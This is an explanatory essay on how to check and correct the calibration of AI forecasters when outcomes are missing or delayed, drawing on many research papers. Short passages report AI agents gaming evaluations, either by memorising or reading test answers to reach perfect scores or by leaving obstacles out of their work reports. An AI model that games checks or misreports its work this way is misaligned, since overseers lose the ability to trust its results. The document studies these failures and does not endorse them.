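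GPT-4 shows that a model can become more popular and more accurate while its calibration gets worse. When OpenAI asked people which of two responses was closer to what the user would have wanted, they preferred GPT-4's to its predecessor's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. Post-training, which included training on human feedback, greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on a test of tempting falsehoods but damaged its calibration. The technical report doesn't separate the effect of human approval from that of the rest of post-training.

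### A second model's grade

A second AI model can grade thousands of answers an hour. When given the correct answer, it mostly has to recognise equivalent answers, such as "Tom Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson", but it still makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, four of which use language models as graders, and warn that these graders may sometimes accept wrong but plausible answers.

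When a model grades an answer without access to the correct one, its grade is only another forecast of whether the answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people, partly because they tend to rate their own mistakes as plausible. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Grading may therefore become less reliable as the models that write the answers improve.

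Optimising for a grade makes wrong answers that pass more common. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time, and the grader passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If the developer generates new answers until one passes, every question gets a passing answer, but only 45% of those answers are right. Training on the grade has a similar effect, because it rewards the wrong answers that pass. A long checklist doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, work can meet every criterion and still contain a serious fabrication, so a separate check compares the work with the source documents and gives it no credit if it finds one.

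### Passing tests

Tests run the code, so their results are closer to a real outcome than an opinion is, but they cover only some of the inputs the code will receive. If three tests check the shipping cost of three orders, a program that stores those three answers will pass them all and fail on a fourth order. A coding agent that is 95% sure its code will pass the tests may be well calibrated about that and still be badly overconfident that the code works.

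Dai and colleagues show how far a program's score on the test answers can diverge from its accuracy against the true probabilities. They asked agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna to write programs that predict outcomes in simulated worlds, and gave some of the agents the answers to the 500 test cases. Many of the programs looked up or memorised the answers and scored 100%. In the version of the paper-review world that hides one important fact, a method that doesn't use the answers can be right at most 90.9% of the time on average. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, average accuracy was below the best achievable level.

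The researchers had told these agents to maximise accuracy on that test set, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would cheat without encouragement. But the researchers cite other work in which coding agents read and used test answers. An operator who treated passing the tests as proof of correct code would record those cases as successes.

### Merged changes

When a maintainer merges a change, they have at least looked at the code and decided that the project should have it. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 coding tasks from real open-source projects and grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. The grade estimates the maintainer's decision, which is itself only an estimate of whether the code works.

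Maintainers can reject correct code because they dislike its style or don't want the feature, and they can merge code with a fault that nobody notices for months. Rejections create selective labels, since nobody learns how the rejected changes would have performed in use. Reverts identify only the faults that somebody finds and traces to the change. Suppose 10 of 100 merged changes contain a serious fault and maintainers revert three of them in the first month. The record then shows 97% success, and an agent that was correctly 90% confident appears underconfident.

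Maintainers also rely partly on the agent's description of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the omissions. The tests didn't measure merges, but they suggest a risk in training agents to get changes accepted, because leaving out a problem can make a change more likely to be merged without improving the code.

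## Carrying calibration over to questions that will not resolve

People often want forecasts of events that nobody can check in time, or ever. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which leading language models estimate the risk of catastrophes. The institute supports this use by noting that the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy, but that accuracy was measured on questions that have resolved. An operator who trusts an assistant's advice because its test answers were well calibrated makes a similar inference.

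The inference assumes that the relation between confidence and correctness is the same in both places. With p for the stated probability, and y equal to 1 if the event happens, this means

P(y = 1 | p) for unresolved questions = P(y = 1 | p) for resolved questions

for every p that the system states. The assumption fails if the unresolved questions include more of a kind on which the system is overconfident, or if the events they ask about are rarer. It also fails if the same evidence means something different in the new setting, or if some questions resolved only because they were easy.

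### Estimating errors without local outcomes

An operator who knows how cases with known outcomes differ from those without can sometimes estimate the model's error on the second group. Suppose a hospital and a village clinic use the same AI model to estimate the probability of pneumonia. The hospital X-rays every patient with a cough, but the clinic has no X-ray machine. At the hospital, the model gave 300 patients an 80% chance of pneumonia, and 240 of them had it, so the model looks calibrated. But 180 of the 200 patients over 65 had pneumonia (90%), compared with 60 of the 100 younger patients (60%). At the clinic, only a third of the patients given an 80% chance are over 65. If the hospital's rates for each age group hold there, about 70% of these patients have pneumonia, and the model's forecast is 10 percentage points too high.

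If patients of the same age with the same forecast have the same risk in both places, the operator can reweight the hospital's outcomes to match the clinic's mix. The weight of each patient in age group x is

w(x) = share of group x at the clinic / share of group x at the hospital

Each older patient counts as 0.5 and each younger one as 2, so the estimated frequency at the clinic is

(180 × 0.5 + 60 × 2) / 300 = 70%

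The model is therefore overconfident by 10 points at a clinic that never supplied an outcome. Reweighting reduces precision somewhat, since these 300 weighted outcomes are about as informative as 200 ordinary ones. Reweighting also can't help with groups that are absent from the hospital's patients, such as children.

A different correction applies if pneumonia is rarer at the clinic but causes the same symptoms. Suppose a simpler model gives every patient either 80% or 20%. Half of the hospital's patients have pneumonia. The model gives the high forecast to 80% of those and to 20% of the others, so it is calibrated there. At the clinic, 380 of 1,000 patients get the high forecast. If q is the share of them with pneumonia, then

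0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.38

and q is 30%. Of the 380 patients with the high forecast, 240 should have pneumonia, which is 63% instead of 80%. The operator has estimated the clinic's base rate without a single X-ray.

Now suppose a virus in the village causes the same symptoms without pneumonia. Only 100 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and 80 of them get the high forecast. So do 300 of the other 900, because they have the virus. The clinic again records 380 high forecasts, and the equation again gives 63%, but the true figure is 21%. The same records also fit a third explanation, that fewer patients have suspicious symptoms but the symptoms mean the same as at the hospital:

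| What differs at the clinic | Pneumonia after an 80% forecast | Pneumonia after a 20% forecast | Pneumonia overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients have suspicious symptoms | 80% | 20% | 43% |
| Fewer patients have pneumonia | 63% | 10% | 30% |
| A virus mimics pneumonia | 21% | 3% | 10% |

The clinic's forecasts are identical in all three cases, so analyzing them cannot tell the cases apart. A doctor who knows about the virus could rule out the first two. A sample of outcomes could also do so, since sending 100 of the 380 patients for an X-ray elsewhere would give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

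### Tests of transfer in language models

Researchers can train a language model's calibration on one set of questions and test it on a different set whose answers they know. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 forecasting questions from Metaculus and about 50,000 that software generated from news articles. Training improved the model's calibration on new forecasting questions and on three benchmarks that are not about the future: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). But an overconfident model could become better calibrated on all of these by lowering its confidence in general, without learning which answers to doubt.

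*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures these two kinds of learning separately. The researchers trained models to judge scientific evidence and tested them on fields left out of training. Calibration transferred to the new fields, but discrimination did not. The base rate in this test was 50%. If it was similar in every field, a model could stay calibrated in a new one just by keeping its average forecast near 50%. That wouldn't work in a field with a different base rate.

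Discrimination transferred much better in *Pinocchio* (2026), which trains a separate model to predict whether a language model's answer is right. The researchers repeated the training four times, leaving out five benchmarks each time. The AUC averaged 0.875 on the omitted benchmarks and 0.877 on the rest. It averaged 0.814 for answers from thirteen language models that were absent from training and 0.862 for models whose answers were included. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, so these figures don't show whether a new model's answers are right 80% of the time when the predicted probability is 80%.

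Recalibration can fail to carry over even between similar questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested standard recalibration methods on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that were not used to fit the methods. The researchers selected these questions by similar topics and trading volume, but the methods still raised the expected calibration error (ECE). A correction that used a second, small language model lowered it.

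Training on one trivia dataset and testing on another gave mixed results in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). The best method had an average calibration error of 0.067, compared with 0.085 for models with ordinary preference training. A rival method still had an error of 0.111 after extra tuning. In *CALIBER* (2026), calibration training on mathematics helped with science and trivia questions, but the calibration curves still departed from the diagonal.

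Differences in difficulty between questions can cause such failures. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for every answer but gets 70% of a test set right, so the operator lowers the stated confidence to 70%. On harder questions, where the model gets 50% right, the new figure is still 20 points too high. On easier questions, where it gets 90% right, the original figure was accurate and the new one is 20 points too low.

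Calibration can also vary by subject even when the overall record is good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

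From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered events from the next few years up to 2100. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

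By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
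|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI progress, although these results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because rapid improvement in language models explains them all. The error has persisted. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, but AI then solved one.

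Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Making every forecast of technological progress more optimistic would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

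A good record of forecasting AI's capabilities may not carry over to forecasting its effects on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical predictions held up but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose long-term estimates to trust. But the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Listening only to the most accurate participants would therefore not clearly favour either high or low estimates. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100.

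The test was also weak. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that trends continue, so the accuracy scores may not have measured much foresight. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

Ordinary questions also give little practice with tiny probabilities. A forecaster can be calibrated between 5% and 95% and still be unable to tell a risk of 0.001% from one a thousand times smaller. A reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when a survey asked for odds instead of percentages.

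### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander uses the example of how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats win, the forecast of a crash under a Republican victory never resolves. An operator can still check conditional forecasts in bulk, using those whose condition came true. But a decision-maker wants to know how the chance of a crash differs between the two possible winners, and each election produces only one of them.

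According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

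Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. Alexander notes that the Democrats may win because the economy is already bad. Suppose a good and a bad economy are equally likely before the election, and the Democrats win 80% of the time in a bad one and 40% in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad with a probability of 70%, and a good one turns bad with a probability of 20%. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy after the election are then

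if the Democrats win: (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 53%

if the Republicans win: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 33%

The forecasts differ by about 21 points, but the election result has no effect on the economy. Asking separately about good and bad starting conditions removes the difference. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast but possible for an AI system. The method still fails if it leaves out an important condition. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no studies of how well it works.

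FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* proposes making causal forecasts only when one person decides, the forecaster has the full context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to reverse. The choice then reveals little that the forecaster didn't already know, so the conditional forecast comes close to a causal one. Full context is hard to get, because a minister who backs a risky policy may have seen a report that the forecaster has not.

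### Simulated worlds as a test

Both branches of a causal question can resolve in a computer game. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and compare what happens with and without the change. They can also replay the same position many times to estimate the true probability of an event.

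*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the institute's test. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict its state at later turns. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Long-range forecasts of a civilisation's treasury were also badly overconfident. The treasury should have fallen below the models' stated lower limit 10% of the time, but at the longest ranges it did so about half the time.

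*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate but may suddenly change course. Such quantities are common in finance and epidemiology, so a good short-term forecasting record in those fields could be particularly misleading.

The institute has also run two small causal tests, in which researchers changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold. In both tests, all nine models forecast the altered game more accurately when they were told about the change.

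A larger benchmark shows how far causal forecasts can lag behind ordinary ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven language models on changes to Freeciv games. For each change, they compared the real effect d with the model's predicted effect d̂, using the score

C = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25, the score is −0.5.

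Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But with a full view of the standard worlds, all eleven scored below 0, so they would have done better to predict no effect. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08. GLM-5.3 was best at ordinary forecasts of quantities but scored −0.25 on effects. Random differences between replays can't explain the negative scores, because a forecast of no effect scores 0 however noisy the games are.

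The models mainly overreacted. They adjusted their forecasts about as much after a placebo (a change with little or no relevant effect) as after a real change. Between 17% and 35% of the predictions in the right direction were more than twice the size of the real effect. Others were too small, so shrinking every prediction by the same factor would not calibrate them.

Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players don't adapt as human opponents would. Alexander argues that the game can still show how much accuracy drops from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones, even if the real world is harder to forecast overall. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between Brier scores in the game and on ForecastBench's questions from real data series. This gives some support for using the game to compare models, but it doesn't show that a model calibrated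 in Freeciv would be calibrated about an election.

### Milestones that resolve early

Forecasters can also look for milestones on the way to a distant event. If a system predicts that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, it should also predict what AI will be able to do by 2030, and those predictions can be checked. A system that is badly wrong about the early steps may be wrong about the whole process.

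The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs most. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

A milestone helps to settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose an observer thinks a concerned group and a sceptical group are equally likely to be right. If the concerned group gives a milestone an 80% chance and the sceptics give it 20%, seeing it happen raises the probability that the concerned group is right from 50% to 80%. If both groups give it 60%, that probability stays at 50% whether or not the milestone happens. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Avital Morris reports that experts and superforecasters agreed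 on many of the tournament's short-term questions while disagreeing strongly about the long-term risks.

Another objection is that accurate forecasts of a milestone leave the later steps untested. For a catastrophe C and a milestone M,

P(C) = P(M) × P(C | M) + P(no M) × P(C | no M)

Suppose two AI systems correctly give the milestone a 50% chance, and both consider the catastrophe impossible without it. If one puts the risk after the milestone at 10% and the other at 1%, their overall forecasts are 5% and 0.5%. Outcomes for milestones like this one would not show which system is right, however many resolved, because the systems disagree only about the risk after the milestone. A milestone closer to the catastrophe could show which is right, but it would resolve later and leave less time to act on the answer.

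## Testing and correcting calibration without outcomes

An operator can compare a model's probabilities with one another even if no outcome ever arrives. If a model gives rain an 80% chance and a dry day 40%, at least one number is wrong, because exactly one of the two will happen. This is a label-free check, a test of predictions that uses no outcomes. It tests whether the probabilities are coherent, that is, whether they obey the laws of probability.

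A model can pass such a check and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives rain an 80% chance and a dry day 20%, every day, in a desert where it rains on 5% of days. The two probabilities add up to 100%, but each is off by 75 percentage points. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) states that label-free checks can show that a model is miscalibrated but can never confirm that it is calibrated.

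A label-free check can't refute a model's calibration using a single question. Whatever chances of rain a model gives, rain might fall that often, and the model would then be calibrated. The check needs at least two answers that constrain each other.

### Betting against the model

Kato treats the model's probabilities as prices, so a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 80 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 40 cents. A bettor who sells the model both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, for a profit of 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

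The profit also reveals something about calibration. If a model is calibrated, tickets that cost 80 cents pay out 80% of the time, so nobody can make money on average by buying or selling them. If they pay out only 70% of the time, a seller earns 10 cents per ticket, which equals the calibration gap. A bettor who trades at most one ticket per question therefore can't earn more on average than the model's average calibration error. Without outcomes, the bettor has to assume the worst possible result each time, and the real profit can only be higher. So, per question,

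guaranteed profit ≤ real profit ≤ calibration error

In the rain example, the guaranteed profit is 20 cents on two questions, or 10 cents per question. If the model gives these answers every day, its average calibration error is at least 10 points, even if nobody ever records the weather.

You can't tell from the bet which forecast is wrong. The dry-day forecast is 20 points too high if it rains on 80% of days, but the rain forecast is 20 points too high if it rains on 60%.

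### One event, two definitions of calibration

How much a bettor can prove depends on how strictly one defines calibration. Ordinary calibration groups forecasts by their stated probability, as a reliability table does, so a bettor testing it must place the same bet on a question whenever the model gives it the same answer. A stricter definition groups cases by the model's answers to both questions, so the bettor may look at both answers before betting.

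Kato shows the difference with an event A and its negation. The model gives four pairs of answers equally often:

| Case | Answer for A | Answer for not A | Profit if each bet depends on one answer | Profit if bets depend on both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0% | 75% | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 1/16 | 3/16 |

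Profits are guaranteed and given in dollars per question. A bettor who sees both answers buys both tickets for a total of 50 cents in case 1 and sells both for $1.50 in case 2. Either way the profit is 50 cents, or 25 cents per question.

A bettor who sees only one answer at a time can't do this. The ticket for "not A" costs 50 cents in both cases, so they would have to buy it in both or sell it in both. The model could even be calibrated in the ordinary sense across both cases. If A always happens in case 2 and never in case 1, the answers for A are perfect, and "not A" happens half the time when the model gives it 50%.

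In cases 3 and 4, the two prices for "not A" differ. The bettor can buy both tickets for 75 cents in case 3 and sell both for $1.25 in case 4, earning 25 cents each time, or 12.5 cents per question. The same bets on A also apply in cases 1 and 2, where they can't lose because the ticket is either free or sells for the full dollar.

The model's calibration error is therefore at least 1/16 (about 6 points) by the ordinary definition and at least 3/16 (about 19 points) by the stricter one. An auditor who reported the average incoherence, 3/16, as ordinary calibration error would claim three times the minimum that can be proved from the answers.

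The ordinary bound can change sharply when the model's answers change only slightly. Cases 1 and 2 alone establish nothing about ordinary calibration, so the bound is zero. But if the model answers 49.9% in case 1 and 50.1% in case 2, the bettor can tell the cases apart by price, and the bound jumps to just over 25 points. Rounding the answers would return the bound to zero. Kato avoids these jumps by making the bettor's stake change gradually with the price. The resulting bounds are lower but much less sensitive to noise.

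### Seven certificates

Kato calls such a lower bound a certificate and tested the method in a preregistered study. Four AI models classified texts from two public datasets, one with four categories and one with 14. One of the models was Jev, the commercial model built to return probabilities. For each text, the models chose a category. They also answered separately, for every category, whether the text belonged to it and whether it did not. The betting software learned from earlier texts and had to fix each bet before seeing the next text.

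All seven certificates were positive, ranging from 0.029 for Jev on the four-category texts to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the 14-category texts. Qwen3.5-4B's average calibration error, in the ordinary sense, was therefore at least 19 percentage points. The chance that any of the seven certificates was false was at most 5%. Jev failed a pilot test on the 14-category texts, so the study has no eighth certificate.

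The certificates were between about half and nine-tenths as large as the calibration errors estimated from these datasets' correct answers. Much of the miscalibration therefore showed up as incoherence, but another model's errors might not. A simpler bettor who always placed the same bets did about as well, so the method mostly found that the model's answers added up to too much or too little on average.

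A certificate also depends on the auditor's logic. If the auditor forgets that a text can belong to a fifth category, even a calibrated model can receive a positive certificate. No label-free check can detect a change in what the answers mean, such as the one in the village where a virus mimicked pneumonia.

### Correcting a strong model with a weaker one

A second model can also supply the constraint. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak but calibrated model to correct a strong, miscalibrated one. In the paper's example, both models forecast whether investments will double in value. The strong model gives half of the investments (group A) a 10% chance and the other half (group B) a 70% chance. The weak model gives every investment a 50% chance.

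If the weak model is calibrated, half of the investments will double. The strong model's average forecast is 40%, so it must be miscalibrated. The smallest correction that raises the average to 50%, measured by squared distance, adds 10 points to every forecast, so forecasts of 10% become 20% and forecasts of 70% become 80%.

This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever happens within the groups. Let a and b be the shares that double in groups A and B. The Brier score falls by

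group A: (0.1 − a)² − (0.2 − a)² = 0.2a − 0.03

group B: (0.7 − b)² − (0.8 − b)² = 0.2b − 0.15

and the average of the two is 0.1(a + b) − 0.09. Since half of all the investments double, a + b = 1, and the fall is 0.01. Three possibilities illustrate this:

| Share that doubles in A and B | Brier score with 10% and 70% | Brier score with 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
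| 80% and 20% | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The method guarantees an improvement, but not good forecasts. In the last row, the strong model has the groups reversed, and the corrected forecasts are still far worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two models contradict each other, meaning no set of outcomes could make both calibrated. If the strong model had given 20% and 80% from the start, its average would have matched the weak model's, and no correction would have been safe, even in the last row.

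They tested the method on three families of language models with 8 billion parameters. In each family, the strong model was the version tuned to follow instructions, and the reference was the base model, which is usually less overconfident because it has not gone through post-training. The researchers fitted the correction to multiple-choice questions without using the answers, then applied it to other questions:

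| Model | ECE on MMLU-Redux, before and after | ECE on CommonsenseQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.127, 0.035 | 0.136, 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.253, 0.134 | 0.210, 0.105 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.166, 0.022 | 0.169, 0.057 |

The ECE fell by more than 40% in every case, with almost no change in accuracy. Known answers still usually helped. Temperature scaling fitted to them gave a clearly lower Brier score than the new method in four of the six tests, and a clearly higher one in one. A simpler label-free method, which sets the temperature using questions where the base and tuned models agree, also had a lower Brier score than the new method in four of the six.

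### If the reference is wrong

The guarantee depends on the weak model's calibration. Suppose that a share r of the investments doubles. Moving the forecasts to 20% and 80% then lowers the Brier score by 0.2r − 0.09. If r is 50%, the score falls by the guaranteed 0.01. If r is 45%, the correction makes no difference, and if r is 40%, it raises the score by 0.01 because the strong model's average was already correct.

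Kong and colleagues prove a general version, in which the guaranteed gain shrinks by a penalty that grows with the square root of the reference's calibration error. The method can still work with an imperfect reference. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the Ministral base model had an ECE of 0.135, and the corrected model had an ECE of 0.057.

Without outcomes, an operator can't tell whether the reference is calibrated. The researchers suggest using prior knowledge of the models or a small sample of questions with known answers. In the investment example, 100 outcomes would give the estimated base rate a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is barely precise enough to tell 50% from 40%.

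### Consistency checks

Researchers have also used coherence to look for mistakes in decisions that are hard to judge. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Nobody can observe whether a jailed suspect would have come to court, but at least one decision in each of these pairs must be wrong.

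They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. But the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, for 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. Searching for these inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so an auditor who finds none in a small random sample has only weak evidence that the program is consistent.

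Improving a model's performance on one check may not improve it on others. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points on 10.9% of questions. Instructing the model to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

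### Does inconsistency predict inaccuracy?

If incoherent forecasters also turn out to be inaccurate, an operator could use coherence to compare forecasters before any question resolves. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on models of that time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated related questions, measured how much a bettor could earn from the forecasts, and compared this with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

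| Measure | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on an exam benchmark | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check in the first row did best on the platform questions, but a similar check with three events did slightly better on the news questions, at 0.75. The score of 0.92 is probably partly due to luck, since there were ten checks to choose from. The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did, which suggests that the relation exists partly because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

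The newer *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found a closer relation. It showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of unnamed shares and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a large fall on the next day. It asked each question in a fresh session. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's probabilities ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but their rank correlation with guaranteed profit was 0.91.

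That result covers one narrow kind of question, and small changes in the prompt can greatly change coherence. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's answers significantly less coherent. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt made its answers almost perfectly coherent, although the model got no new information about the shares. An auditor should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions and use the same format for every model.

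Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on single days 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed a guaranteed profit of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. An operator can detect incoherence in ten-year forecasts today, but will have to wait ten years to find out whether the incoherence predicted their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues have prepared a similar test with 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028.

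All these correlations compare whole models. An operator may also want to know which of one model's answers to distrust. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

Some violations persisted on particular questions, and these were a sign that the model's answers were wrong. Longer reasoning was not related to them.

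### Making forecasts coherent

An operator who finds incoherent forecasts can replace them with the nearest coherent ones. For the 80% chance of rain and 40% chance of a dry day, these are 70% and 30%. The average Brier score over the two questions falls from 0.10 to 0.09 if it rains and from 0.50 to 0.49 if it doesn't. Like the correction of the investment forecasts, this guarantees an improvement of 0.01.

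The guarantee covers the two questions together, so the score on one of them can still get worse. An operator who cares only about rain would see the score worsen from 0.04 to 0.09 if it rains. Kato adds that such a correction can even increase the calibration error. The forecasts pass every coherence check after the correction, so the operator can no longer use incoherence as a warning sign.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several corrections on ForecastBench, the benchmark of forecasting questions. For each question, a language model wrote related ones, such as its negation and a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. A forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answered them all. The last column shows the change in errors among probabilities that should sum to 100%:

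| Correction | Brier score | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model revises the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained language model revises the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

Two methods made the forecasts perfectly coherent, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The best method trains a model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The model also learned from resolved questions, so its success doesn't show that coherence can replace outcomes.

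Training a model on coherence alone would be risky, because a forecaster that gives 50% to every question passes the negation check and gives the same forecast however a question is worded. Paleka and colleagues found that correcting forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably improve accuracy or performance on other checks.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Other methods replace the missing outcome with someone else's report. Economists developed them for people, but an operator could apply them to AI models.

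Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. Suppose two models read the same X-rays, half of which show pneumonia. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the first model sees pneumonia, the chance that the second does too is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The operator treats the first model's report of pneumonia as a 68% forecast that the second will report pneumonia, and a report of healthy lungs as a 32% forecast. If the first model detects pneumonia and reports it, its average Brier score is 0.22. If it reports healthy lungs instead, the score is 0.35. Lower scores are better, so the first model does better by reporting honestly, as long as the second model is honest too.

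But if both models report pneumonia for every patient, each scores 0.10, better than honest models do. The operator also needs the base rate and the models' accuracy to calculate the 68%.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require that knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. A respondent then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

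for their answer, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, plus a reward for predicting the shares well. The method rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

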